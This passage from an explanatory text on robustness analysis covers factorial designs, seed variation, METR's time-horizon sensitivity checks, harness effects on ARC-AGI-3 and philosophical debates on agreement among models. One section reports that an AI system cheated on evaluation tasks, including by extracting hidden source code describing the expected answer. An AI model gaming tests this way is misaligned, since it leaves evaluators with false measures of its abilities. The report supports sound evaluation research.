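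| Clinic | Each clinic's camera adds a tint, and some clinics see more cancer | Keep |
| Skin around the mole | Skin colour indicates the patient's risk, whatever the mole looks like | Keep |
| Starting weights | The networks had already trained on colour photographs of everyday objects | Keep |
| Learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) | The team chose a rate that suited the colour photographs | Screen first |
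| Image compression | It usually discards more detail in colour than in brightness, which should shrink the gap | Drop |
| Architecture | Nobody on the team can suggest how | Drop, and limit the claim to this architecture |
| Lighting at future clinics | It cannot, because it affects only later use | Drop |

To vary the source of the diagnoses, the team uses the 6,000 moles that also have a laboratory result from a biopsy. Doctors tend to remove moles that look suspicious, so these moles are not typical. The team therefore trains the networks on these photographs twice, once with the doctors' diagnoses and once with the laboratory's. If the networks learned only the doctors' habits, the gap should appear in the first case and mostly disappear in the second.

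To test the effect of the clinics, the team selects photographs so that the proportion of malignant moles is the same at every clinic, which leaves 8,000. The smaller training set could alter the gap by itself, so the team also trains on 8,000 photographs chosen at random and compares the results.

The other two tests are simpler. In one, the team blanks out the skin around each mole in both the colour and the grey photographs. In the other, it trains both kinds of network from random starting weights.

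Small trial networks are enough to screen the learning rate. If the colour and grey versions do best at the same rate, the team drops this condition too. If not, the team has to choose a rate for each version before measuring the gap.

Each measurement of the gap takes ten training runs, because the team trains the colour and grey versions with five seeds each. The original comparison and the tests the team kept need 70 full runs. Testing every combination of two options for each of the eight conditions would need 2,560.

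The team writes down the list, the reasons and the tolerance before the first run. Otherwise, if the gap disappeared when it used the laboratory's diagnoses, the team would be tempted to decide that 6,000 photographs had been too few for a fair test.

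## Running the variations and measuring whether the result holds

The mole team plans to change one condition at a time, restoring each before changing the next. This approach takes the least work, but it can miss failures that occur only when two conditions change together.

### Changes that matter only in combination

Suppose the networks in the X-ray example assign an average infection probability of 0.80 to infected patients and 0.20 to healthy ones. The result under test is the difference of 0.60, and the tolerance allows it to fall to 0.50. The engineers suspect that the networks rely on the letter printed by the hospital that treated most of the infected patients. That hospital's machine also leaves a dark border around its images.

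The engineers cover the letter in every image, retrain the networks and get a difference of 0.58. They then uncover the letter, crop the border and retrain, which gives 0.59. The result seems robust when they test the changes separately, but the difference would fall to 0.10 if they made both changes in the same run. Either clue is enough to identify the hospital, so networks that lose one learn to use the other.

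If the two losses had simply added up, the difference would have fallen by 0.03, to 0.57. Statisticians call the discrepancy an interaction. For two changes A and B, and a result y,

interaction = y(A and B) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither).

Here that is 0.10 − 0.58 − 0.59 + 0.60, or −0.47. Calculating it requires a run in which both conditions change, which a plan that changes one condition at a time never includes.

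### Four designs and their costs

A full factorial design runs every combination of settings, so the team can measure every interaction among the conditions it varies. The number of runs doubles with each two-valued condition. Ten such conditions need 1,024 runs, whereas changing them one at a time needs only 11, the original and one for each change. A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen subset of the combinations, and random sampling draws a setting for every condition in each run. For any of these designs, the team has to multiply the number of runs by the number of seeds.

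| Design for ten two-valued conditions | Runs | Runs with five seeds | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 11 | 55 | The effect of each change when everything else stays at its original setting |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | 5,120 | Every effect and every interaction |
| Fractional factorial | 32 | 160 | The average effect of each change, and signs of interactions |
| Random sampling | Any number, such as 30 | 150 | Roughly how often the result fails |

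The fractional design saves runs by giving up the ability to tell some explanations apart. Suppose the X-ray engineers add a third condition, halving the learning rate, which in fact makes no difference. A full factorial would take eight runs. They choose these four:

| Letter | Border | Learning rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | Original | 0.60 |
| Covered | Visible | Halved | 0.58 |
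| Visible | Cropped | Halved | 0.59 |
| Covered | Cropped | Original | 0.10 |

The average is about 0.59 with the halved learning rate and 0.35 with the original one, so halving the rate appears to strengthen the result by about 0.24. But from these four runs, the engineers cannot distinguish the effect of the learning rate from the interaction between the letter and the border. They learn that something can destroy the result, and they can run the other four combinations to find out what.

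A well-chosen set of 32 runs for ten conditions avoids this mistake, because no interaction between two conditions can be mistaken for the effect of a third. But 32 runs are too few to separate the interactions of all 45 pairs. Any two conditions still change together in eight of the runs, so the collapse to 0.10 would be hard to miss.

A fractional design also needs fewer runs for the same precision. Each condition has one setting in 16 of the 32 runs and the other in the remaining 16, so every comparison uses all 32 runs, and 32 seeds if each run has its own. A team that changes one condition at a time would need 16 seeds for each of its 11 variants, or 176 runs, to measure each change as precisely.

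Random sampling suits conditions such as the learning rate, which can take any value in a range. It also quickly finds interactions between two conditions. If every condition has an even chance of changing, each run has a one in four chance of removing both the letter and the border, and the chance that ten runs all miss this combination is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. But if a result fails only when five particular conditions all change, 30 random runs have about a 39 per cent chance of never trying that combination.

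A team limited to the one-at-a-time plan can still add a twelfth run that changes all ten conditions at once. If the result holds in that run too, a large interaction is less likely, although some of the changes could be cancelling each other out.

### Deciding whether the result held

The mole team has already set its tolerance at a gap of at least three percentage points, but the measured gap varies from seed to seed.

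It is a common mistake to call a result robust because the new gap doesn't differ significantly from the old one. Suppose the team blanks out the skin around each mole and trains five pairs of networks. The average gap is 4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range from a method that captures the true value 95 per cent of the time) from 1 to 7. The interval includes the original gap of 6, so the team has found no significant change. But it also includes gaps of 1 and 2, which would count as failures. Small, noisy experiments usually find no significant difference, so training fewer networks could make the result more likely to pass this test.

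A better test is to compare the whole interval with the tolerance of 3 points. The result holds if the interval lies entirely above 3 and fails if it lies entirely below. If the interval includes 3, as it does here, the team doesn't know yet and needs more runs. With the same average and spread, about 25 pairs of networks would narrow the interval to between 3 and 5, just enough to decide.

Teams that sample variants at random often want to know how many of all possible variants could fail. Even if a result holds in every sampled variant, it may fail in a sizeable share of the others. Suppose it holds in all 30 variants that a team draws. If 10 per cent of all possible variants failed, the chance of drawing 30 successes would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. This is just below the 5 per cent threshold that statisticians conventionally use to rule a possibility out, so the team cannot exclude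 a failure rate slightly under 10 per cent.

The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how often a result might fail. If the result holds in all n variants tested, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small failure rate p. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 variants with no failures.

The rule covers only the range the team sampled from. Thirty learning rates drawn between 0.0001 and 0.001 provide no guarantee about 0.01. The rule also requires random draws, so a team cannot apply it to the ten hand-picked changes in a one-at-a-time plan.

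### Repeating the training with new seeds

The seed is the easiest condition to sample at random, but doing so takes a lot of compute when each run trains a whole language model. Sellam and colleagues did this for one model when they released their 25 copies of BERT. *PolyPythias* (2025) extends the approach to five model sizes, adding 45 training runs to Pythia, an existing family of language models, for a total of ten seeds at each size.

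*PolyPythias* compares the runs' task performance, internal representations and weight changes during training. It concludes that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is reassuring for researchers who can do only one run, but they have no other runs to check whether theirs is an exception. Ten seeds can also miss rare failures. Even if all ten runs at one model size had agreed, as many as 26 per cent of seeds could still behave differently.

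### When the scoring makes a result look fragile

A language model's score depends partly on how the tester words and formats the question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took prompts containing a few solved examples and changed their formatting but not their meaning. Such a change might replace a colon with a dash. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more solved examples and extra training to follow instructions did not remove this sensitivity to formatting.

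That figure is a maximum, so it does not show the effect of a typical change of format. For comparing models, it matters more that how well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another. If one model scores 70 per cent under one format and 60 under another, and a second model scores 62 and 72, which model scores higher depends on the format. Sclar and colleagues therefore question whether researchers can validly compare models using a single, arbitrarily chosen format.

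*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines whether this kind of sensitivity comes from the models or from how researchers evaluate them. Scoring could cause it. Suppose a model picks the right option in 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions under each of two formats. Under the first, it replies with a single letter. Under the second, half of its correct replies are full sentences, such as "The answer is B". A program that accepts only a single letter would score the model at 80 per cent under the first format and 40 per cent under the second. A person reading the replies would give it 80 per cent both times.

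A tester can check for this with a small factorial design, using two formats and scoring each in two ways. If changing the format lowers accuracy only under the strict scoring, the model's knowledge is robust to the format, and the apparent fragility is an artefact of the scoring. The drop would still matter to a company whose software can read only single letters, because the company is testing whether the model gives a usable answer, and that result is fragile.

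### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has varied the assumptions behind its own best-known measurement. A system's 50 per cent time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task at which the system should succeed half the time. The length of a task is the time that a human expert needs for it. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in early 2026, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each system, METR fits a curve to the results:

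probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, a system from Anthropic, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6. The curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success on a 12-hour task, 80 per cent on a task of just over an hour, and 98 per cent on a one-minute task.

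This curve is also a model with idealizations. It assumes that how hard a task is for an AI system depends only on how long it takes a human, that METR knows this time exactly, and that success declines along a curve of one particular shape. In a March note, METR (2026) changed many of these assumptions and reported how far the horizons moved. The note focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to these changes.

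| Change | Shift in the 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | Up to 35 per cent lower for recent systems |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 40 per cent lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10 per cent for others |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15 per cent lower for recent systems |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 36 per cent lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |
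| Remove the weights that stop large groups of similar tasks from dominating, or drop the set of very short tasks | Less than 10 per cent |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting program. An extra term had made every curve too shallow, and removing it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent.

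The shape of the curve matters because of failures on easy tasks. Under a steep curve, failure on a one-minute task is almost impossible, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. For a strong system like Opus 4.6, a shallower curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to limit this effect. METR tested the effect by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the edited record was strictly better than the real one. At least three of the 12 hours therefore seem to be an artefact of the curve.

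The large effect of leaving out public tasks, by contrast, comes almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate.

The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. It relies mostly on estimates for long tasks, and in January METR (2026) noted that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

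METR cannot remove this noise, but it can add more and extrapolate backwards to estimate the horizon without it. The fitted trend implies that adding the same amount of noise again would raise the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 57 per cent. If removing noise has the reverse effect, the true horizon is 12 hours divided by 1.57, or about 7.6 hours. The method is unreliable because it extends a trend beyond the data. In some simulations the extra noise had no effect, and in others it more than doubled the horizon.

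Two of the changes in these checks also interact, but unlike the clues in the X-rays, they largely overlap. Giving every system's curve the same steepness lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to a little over 8 hours. Under the original curve, correcting for noise lowers the horizon by 36 per cent. Someone who had tried these changes separately might multiply the two reductions and predict about 5.3 hours. But under the shared-steepness curve, the noise correction lowers the horizon by only 6 per cent, to 7 hours 51 minutes.

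Some variants deserve more weight than others. METR tested each curve by leaving out a group of similar tasks and predicting the results on them. The curve with shared steepness predicted best, which is a reason to prefer its lower figure to the published 12 hours. Most of METR's other changes also lowered the horizon, so the published figure was probably too high, even though METR found that reasonable choices generally gave figures within its very wide confidence intervals.

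### Whether the trend is more robust than the horizons

Many people care less about one system's horizon than about how quickly horizons double. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. If every true horizon were half the published one, a published rise from 2 hours to 4 would be a rise from 1 hour to 2 over the same months.

METR's March note left several changes for later, including one to account for people who attempted a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), a forum user, has since made this change in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that it raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.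 However, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length, and the doubling time could change. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Another re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), drops the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems improve at a constant rate.

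The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks the suite contains, as METR noted when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January. METR has since changed the suite again. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes its own robustness checks. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figures from the March note apply to the older suite.

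### When the system cheats

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public system it had tested with the same basic software.

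| How METR scored the cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice between 11.3 and 71 hours may still matter even though their intervals overlap. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the resulting interval is so wide. METR also warns that, before the November update, its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

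The scoring rules measure different things, so more seeds or a better curve would not settle the question. The score measures how well the system does the task as its designers intended if cheating counts as failure, and how often the system gets the answer accepted by any means if cheating counts as success. Finding out what the system could do if it stopped cheating requires new runs in which it cannot cheat.

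METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading systems.

### One system in two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects an AI system to a test and controls, among other things, what the system can remember between steps. The foundation ARC Prize varied the harness when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the system's actions with those of human players.

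ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses at each of six levels of reasoning effort, a full factorial design with 12 combinations. The standard harness is the same for every developer's systems and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations instead of losing them.

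| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Varying the reasoning effort changes Astra's score by 45 percentage points in the standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter harness, so a test in the Provider Adapter harness alone would suggest that effort hardly matters. The advantage of the Provider Adapter harness ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort, so no single number describes the effect of changing the harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, so scores do not rise steadily with effort.

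The harness affects other systems too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The model scored 13.3 per cent with ARC Prize's official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed its history. Measuring how much each setting contributed would take separate runs with only one of them turned on. OpenAI argues that testers should use its settings because its products do. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can compare developers on equal terms, and now publishes both scores with labels.

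Comparisons between models are misleading when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness. Astra probably also leads in a harness with OpenAI's settings, but the available scores at maximum effort, 98.6 per cent for Astra and 38.3 per cent for Sol, come from different sets of games.

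## Judging what agreement or disagreement shows

After the runs, the analyst knows which variants reproduced the result but still has to judge what this implies about the target system. Philosophers have argued since 1993 about whether agreement among simplified models is evidence at all, and disagreement can have several causes.

### Whether false models can agree on a truth

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober asked in 1993 why anyone should believe a result just because several false models share it. *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins 1993) sets out the three cases they considered. If modellers know that one of the models is true, and every model implies the result, then the result is true. If they know that all the models are false, or do not know whether any of them is true, the agreement does not prove the result.

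Models can agree on a false result when they all leave out the same factor. The basic Lotka–Volterra equations and Weisberg's two variants all leave out fighting among predators, and all imply that poison increases the prey population. This can be false for a species whose predators fight each other, and adding a fourth model that also left out the fighting would not reveal the error.

Orzack and Sober also objected to the word "independent". Competing models cannot be logically independent, because if one is true the others are false. Houkes and colleagues illustrate this with versions of Schelling's checkerboard that differ in how far agents look around them. At most one distance can be right for a given city. Models of the same thing are usually not statistically independent either, because they share assumptions, so once one produces a result, the others become more likely to produce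 it. Their agreement may therefore reflect those assumptions rather than the world.

Levins answered that Orzack and Sober had counted every partly false model as simply false, although most scientific models are partly true. He wrote C for the core that the models share, and V₁, V₂ and so on for the parts that vary. If C with V₁ implies the result R, and C with V₂ implies it too, and so on, then

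C and (V₁ or V₂ or …) implies R.

If the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so the core C alone implies the result R. If they do not, Levins thought that the wider the range modellers had covered, the more confident they could be that C usually implies R. He denied that this method could lead to truth without observation. Biologists rely on observation to choose the core and the plausible variants, and again to test what the core predicts.

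When the variants cover every possibility, this argument does not need them to be independent. If waves of a certain length travel at the same speed over every possible depth of open sea, it doesn't matter how closely related the calculations for those depths are. Usually, though, the variants cover only some of the possibilities and the modeller has to guess about the rest, so independence matters. In *Going Outside the Model*, Bycroft (2010) argues that independence was Orzack and Sober's real concern, and that Levins and Weisberg failed to address it because their replies were mainly about the role of data.

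### What the shared part contributes

Weisberg's defence depends on what he calls low-level confirmation. Before they vary a model's assumptions, ecologists have reason to think that certain mathematical structures can represent certain features of a population. He holds that this background support lets a robust theorem apply to real populations. If the models are diverse enough and ecologists also observe the predicted result, he thinks the population very likely has the corresponding causal structure.

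Houkes and Vaesen doubt that the robustness analysis adds much here. If the background support covers only the broad framework of coupled equations, it gives no reason to prefer the Lotka–Volterra equations to others in that framework. If it covers the Lotka–Volterra equations themselves, most of the support existed before the analysis. They give the example of models in which springs connect objects on a frictionless surface. Varying the stiffness of the springs may show that all the models share some behaviour, but it cannot make the assumption of a frictionless surface more credible.

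Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni make a more modest claim. According to Houkes and colleagues, they accept the argument about independence but think it misses why modellers vary tractability assumptions. If the result survives these changes, the modeller can rule out one source of error. They describe this as "coping with unavoidable falsity rather than finding the truth".

Their defence has two conditions. The assumptions that describe the causes at work must be reasonably realistic, and evidence from outside the analysis has to show this. The modeller must also have no prior reason to think that the alternative simplifications affect the result in the same way. An economist who replaces one smooth demand curve with another of nearly the same shape probably fails the second condition.

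Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's dilemma still applies here, because the false assumptions left in place could be responsible for the agreement. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts this limit on what robustness can establish. It holds that we can be highly confident in a robust theorem only if we show that the result does not depend on any false assumption in the family of models, a condition it calls absolute independence.

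In 2021, Harris criticised the notion of independence used by Kuorikoski and colleagues. They counted two simplifications as independent only if learning that the core produces the result with one does not change a modeller's belief about whether it would with the other. Harris argued that this belief does change, because the core appears in both derivations. One success gives the modeller more reason to think that the core is responsible, and so to expect a second. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, finds this argument cogent but points out that it assumes that a successful derivation counts in favour of the core, which is exactly what defenders of robustness analysis wanted to establish.

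McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a different objection in 2025. If a set of equations implies a result, that implication is a mathematical truth. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so learning one cannot raise the probability of anything else. Lehtinen replies that real modellers do not know all the consequences of their assumptions in advance. On his account, a new derivation that uses an assumption should raise a modeller's confidence that the result needs it, and a derivation without the assumption should lower that confidence. The second rule also handles irrelevant assumptions. If someone adds "the moon is made of green cheese" to a model, the result can still be derived without it, so confidence that the result needs it should fall.

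Suppose a modeller thinks that exactly one of three assumptions is responsible for the Volterra principle. She gives a 40 per cent probability to the way the two species affect each other, 30 per cent to the assumption that prey cannot hide, and 30 per cent to the assumption that crowding does not affect the predators. She then adds hiding places to the model and gets the same result, which rules out the second assumption. Her confidence in the first rises from 40 per cent to 0.4/0.7, or 57 per cent. She now gives the other 43 per cent to the assumption about crowding, which she has not tested and which fails when crowded predators fight.

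Lehtinen claims that agreement among models raises confidence, but not necessarily to a high level. That confidence is about whether the models' shared core leads to the result. Observation is needed to establish whether real fish have that core.

Agreement among models shows that the result does not depend on the assumptions the analyst changed. It also gives some further reason to believe that the result holds for the target system if separate evidence supports the assumptions the models share. But if nobody has checked those shared assumptions against the world, agreement gives little reason to believe them or the result.

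### Calculating what independence is worth

Dethier argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that agreement among models can confirm a claim just as agreement among experiments can, and that the same factors determine how strongly it does so. If so, the usual calculations for combining evidence apply to models too.

Suppose a claim about the target system is as likely to be true as false. Each model yields it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. Each independent agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After n of them, the probability that the claim is true is

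1.8ⁿ / (1.8ⁿ + 1).

The claim has a probability of 0.64 if one model agrees and 0.95 if five independent models agree. Five copies of one model give only 0.64, because once the first copy has produced the result, the other four must do the same. Models are independent in this sense if, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, one model's output would not help predict another's. Models can meet this condition even if they contradict each other.

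Wimsatt's warning about illusory robustness is hard to apply because analysts are seldom sure whether their models are independent. The middle column of this table assumes a 10 per cent chance that an unnoticed shared assumption makes all the models give the same output.

| Models that all agree | Certainly independent | 10 per cent chance of hidden copies | Certainly copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
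| 5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 20 | Over 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 50 | Over 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

With even this small doubt, the probability never rises much above 0.90, and it falls when more than seven models agree. Each model misses a true result one time in ten, so twenty independent models would all produce it only about 12 per cent of the time, while twenty copies of one model would all produce it 90 per cent of the time. Perfect agreement among many imperfect models is therefore a sign that they are not independent.

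The figures 0.9 and 0.5 are invented, and modellers rarely have a track record they could use to estimate such figures. Agreement is no evidence for a claim if the model would yield the claim just as readily when it was false. This happens when a modeller keeps revising a model until it agrees, and it can happen when modellers reject variants that disagree. Houkes and colleagues describe how Weisberg and Reisman, in their work on the Volterra principle, set aside an agent-based model that did not show the principle and used a more sophisticated one that did.

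### Networks that share data and methods

Suppose a team trains five networks with different architectures on one hospital's X-rays, and all five detect infections well. Every network can use the letter that the hospital prints in the corner, so the five results together are little more evidence about lungs than one would be. If three of the networks had learned from one hospital's images and two from another's, and networks with the same data always agreed, the team would have two independent agreements. With the figures above, that gives a probability of 0.76, rather than the 0.95 for five independent agreements.

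Developers train large language models on overlapping collections of web text, mostly use variants of one architecture, the transformer, and sometimes train one model on the outputs of another. A researcher who asks several of these models a factual question and treats their agreement as a sign of truth can therefore mistake a common web error for a well-supported fact.

Accuracy scores do not reveal whether two models make the same errors, so the researcher has to compare their wrong answers. When two models both miss a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, they would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose independently and with equal probability. A higher rate suggests a shared error but does not prove shared training, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts 60 per cent of wrong answers and the others 20 per cent each, models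 choosing independently will match 44 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). A better baseline is how often a model gives the same wrong answers as people, or as other models with little history in common.

Even a few shared errors can make agreement between models much weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose three models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently and choose evenly among the wrong options, a unanimous answer is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that they all give the same wrong answer to one question in ten because they share a false assumption, and err independently on the rest. If each model still scores 80 per cent overall, a unanimous answer is right only 86 per cent of the time.

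Shared data do not weaken the evidence when the result under test is about the models themselves. If the claim is that language models trained on web text make a certain mistake, the web text is part of the target system, and five models that make the mistake are five instances of what the claim describes. They are still poor evidence about models trained on other data.

Retraining a network is also more informative than repeating a derivation. Lehtinen notes that we learn nothing by deriving a result twice from the same assumptions, but can learn something by repeating an experiment. Training with a new seed is more like an experiment, because nobody can work out the outcome beforehand.

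### Climate ensembles

Climate scientists have the same problem with ensembles, in which climate models from different research centres run the same scenarios. The centres exchange ideas and code, and several European models use the same ocean model, NEMO. The models also have to approximate anything smaller than their grid cells, including most individual clouds. The number of models that agree therefore overstates the evidence, as it does with networks that share a hospital.

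Climate scientists also do control runs, in which they leave out the extra carbon dioxide. Lehtinen reports that these runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. The warming is robust to many changes in the models but not to the removal of its supposed cause, which is better evidence about the cause than agreement alone.

The temperature record can also support forecasts indirectly. The same models simulate past warming and forecast future warming, but scientists can check only the past results against observations. If modellers show that both results depend on the same components, and not on certain false assumptions, then the match with the past is some reason to believe the forecast. It is a weaker reason if they adjusted the models to fit the past.

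On Lehtinen's account, reproducing a result in another model can also reduce support for an explanation of that result. If a model reproduced past warming without carbon dioxide, the warming would hold across more models, but scientists would have less reason to think that carbon dioxide caused it. Something similar has happened to Schelling's model. Pancs and Vriend obtained segregation from agents who prefer integration, which made segregation a more robust result but made a segregated city weaker evidence that its residents prefer their own group.

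Even if a model produces a result without a particular cause, that cause may still operate in the world. Schelling's checkerboard model produces segregation without any racist planning officials, but Lehtinen notes that such officials could also be enough to segregate a real city.

Engineers can do the equivalent of a control run on a network without interpreting its weights, for example by blackening the lungs in every X-ray and training again. If accuracy hardly falls, the original networks may not have relied on the lungs, even if many of them agreed. Indirect support from past observations is harder to get for networks, because it requires knowing which components of a network produce each result.

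### When a variant disagrees

In the calculation above, one failure among five independent models lowers the probability of the claim from 0.95 to 0.68, assuming the failed variant was a fair test. The result may have been an artefact, or a real effect that occurs only under some conditions, but the variant may also have failed because the change broke the model.

The mole networks were right 86 per cent of the time in colour and 80 per cent in grey. Suppose the team retrains them from random starting weights, and half of the test photographs show malignant moles. If the colour networks fall to 80 per cent and the grey ones stay there, the gap was probably an artefact of the earlier practice on everyday colour photographs. If both fall to 52 per cent, the networks have learned almost nothing and could not have shown a gap even if colour mattered. To avoid mistaking this failure for evidence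 of an artefact, the team can decide beforehand what any working variant must achieve, such as 75 per cent accuracy with colour photographs.

The gap might instead persist for patients with light skin and disappear for those with dark skin, while the networks classify both groups well. Colour would then carry extra information only for patients with light skin, and the team should narrow its claim to them rather than withdraw it.

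### A result that reversed

Models of how scientists choose their projects show how much an idealization can matter. A scientific community often does best if a few people work on a less promising approach in case the most promising one fails. But if every scientist wants to follow the most promising approach, nobody will work on the alternative. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens built models in which self-interest solves this problem. If scientists' rewards depend on how much they add to a project's chance of success, they avoid crowded projects, and the community ends up close to the best division of labour.

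*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, by Muldoon and Weisberg, questions two of the assumptions. One is that every scientist knows how many people are working on each project. The other is that everyone knows how a project's chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg represent this chance as

P = K / (1 + e^(−rN)),

where N is the number of scientists on the project, K is its highest possible chance of success and r is how easy it is. With 500 scientists, and two projects that differ only in having r = 0.02 and r = 0.03, the best division puts about 292 people on the harder project and 208 on the easier one.

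In the simulation, 500 scientists are scattered over a square 35 units wide, whose opposite edges join up. Distance stands for difficulty of communication, and each scientist sees only the choices of those within a certain radius. When everyone could see everyone, the simulation gave the same pattern as Strevens's equations. This agreement was important because it showed that turning the equations into individual agents had not broken the model.

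They then reduced the radius. At 12 units or less, most scientists chose the easier project, although the best division would have put most of them on the harder one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project.

The formula shows why. A scientist who sees all 500 people divided evenly between the two projects above finds that one more person would help the harder project about eight times as much as the easier one. A scientist who sees only ten people, five on each project, finds that one more person would help the easier project about 1.5 times as much as the harder one. Scientists who see only a few others do not notice how crowded the easier project is, so they join it.

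Muldoon and Weisberg also let scientists disagree about how easy each project was. As the standard deviation of their beliefs rose from 0.005 to 0.01 and then 0.02, the share of scientists on the wrong project rose from 1 to 2.5 and then 7 per cent. The last figure is doubtful. If beliefs about the harder project follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, about one scientist in six will have a negative value and think that extra colleagues make success less likely. Unless the program excludes negative values, this variant is partly broken.

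When Muldoon and Weisberg weakened both assumptions together, the division of labour was worse than with either change alone at radii above 9 units. Between 9 and 5 units, it moved back towards the original result. A narrow view makes the easier project look too attractive, but disagreement about difficulty leads some people to overrate the harder one, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Someone who tested only that range could have mistaken the agreement for robustness.

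Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that the original models cannot explain how real scientists divide their work. But they grant that scientists may know what everyone else is doing in a few small fields, such as the one that discovered the structure of DNA. The original result is therefore better described as conditional on that knowledge than as a pure artefact. However, small fields can divide their work badly when scientists disagree slightly about how difficult the projects are. With only 50 scientists in the model, about 17 per cent worked on the harder project when they should have been on the easier one.

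The new simulations contain idealizations too. The formula as published gives a project with no scientists half its maximum chance of success, which could matter most in small communities.

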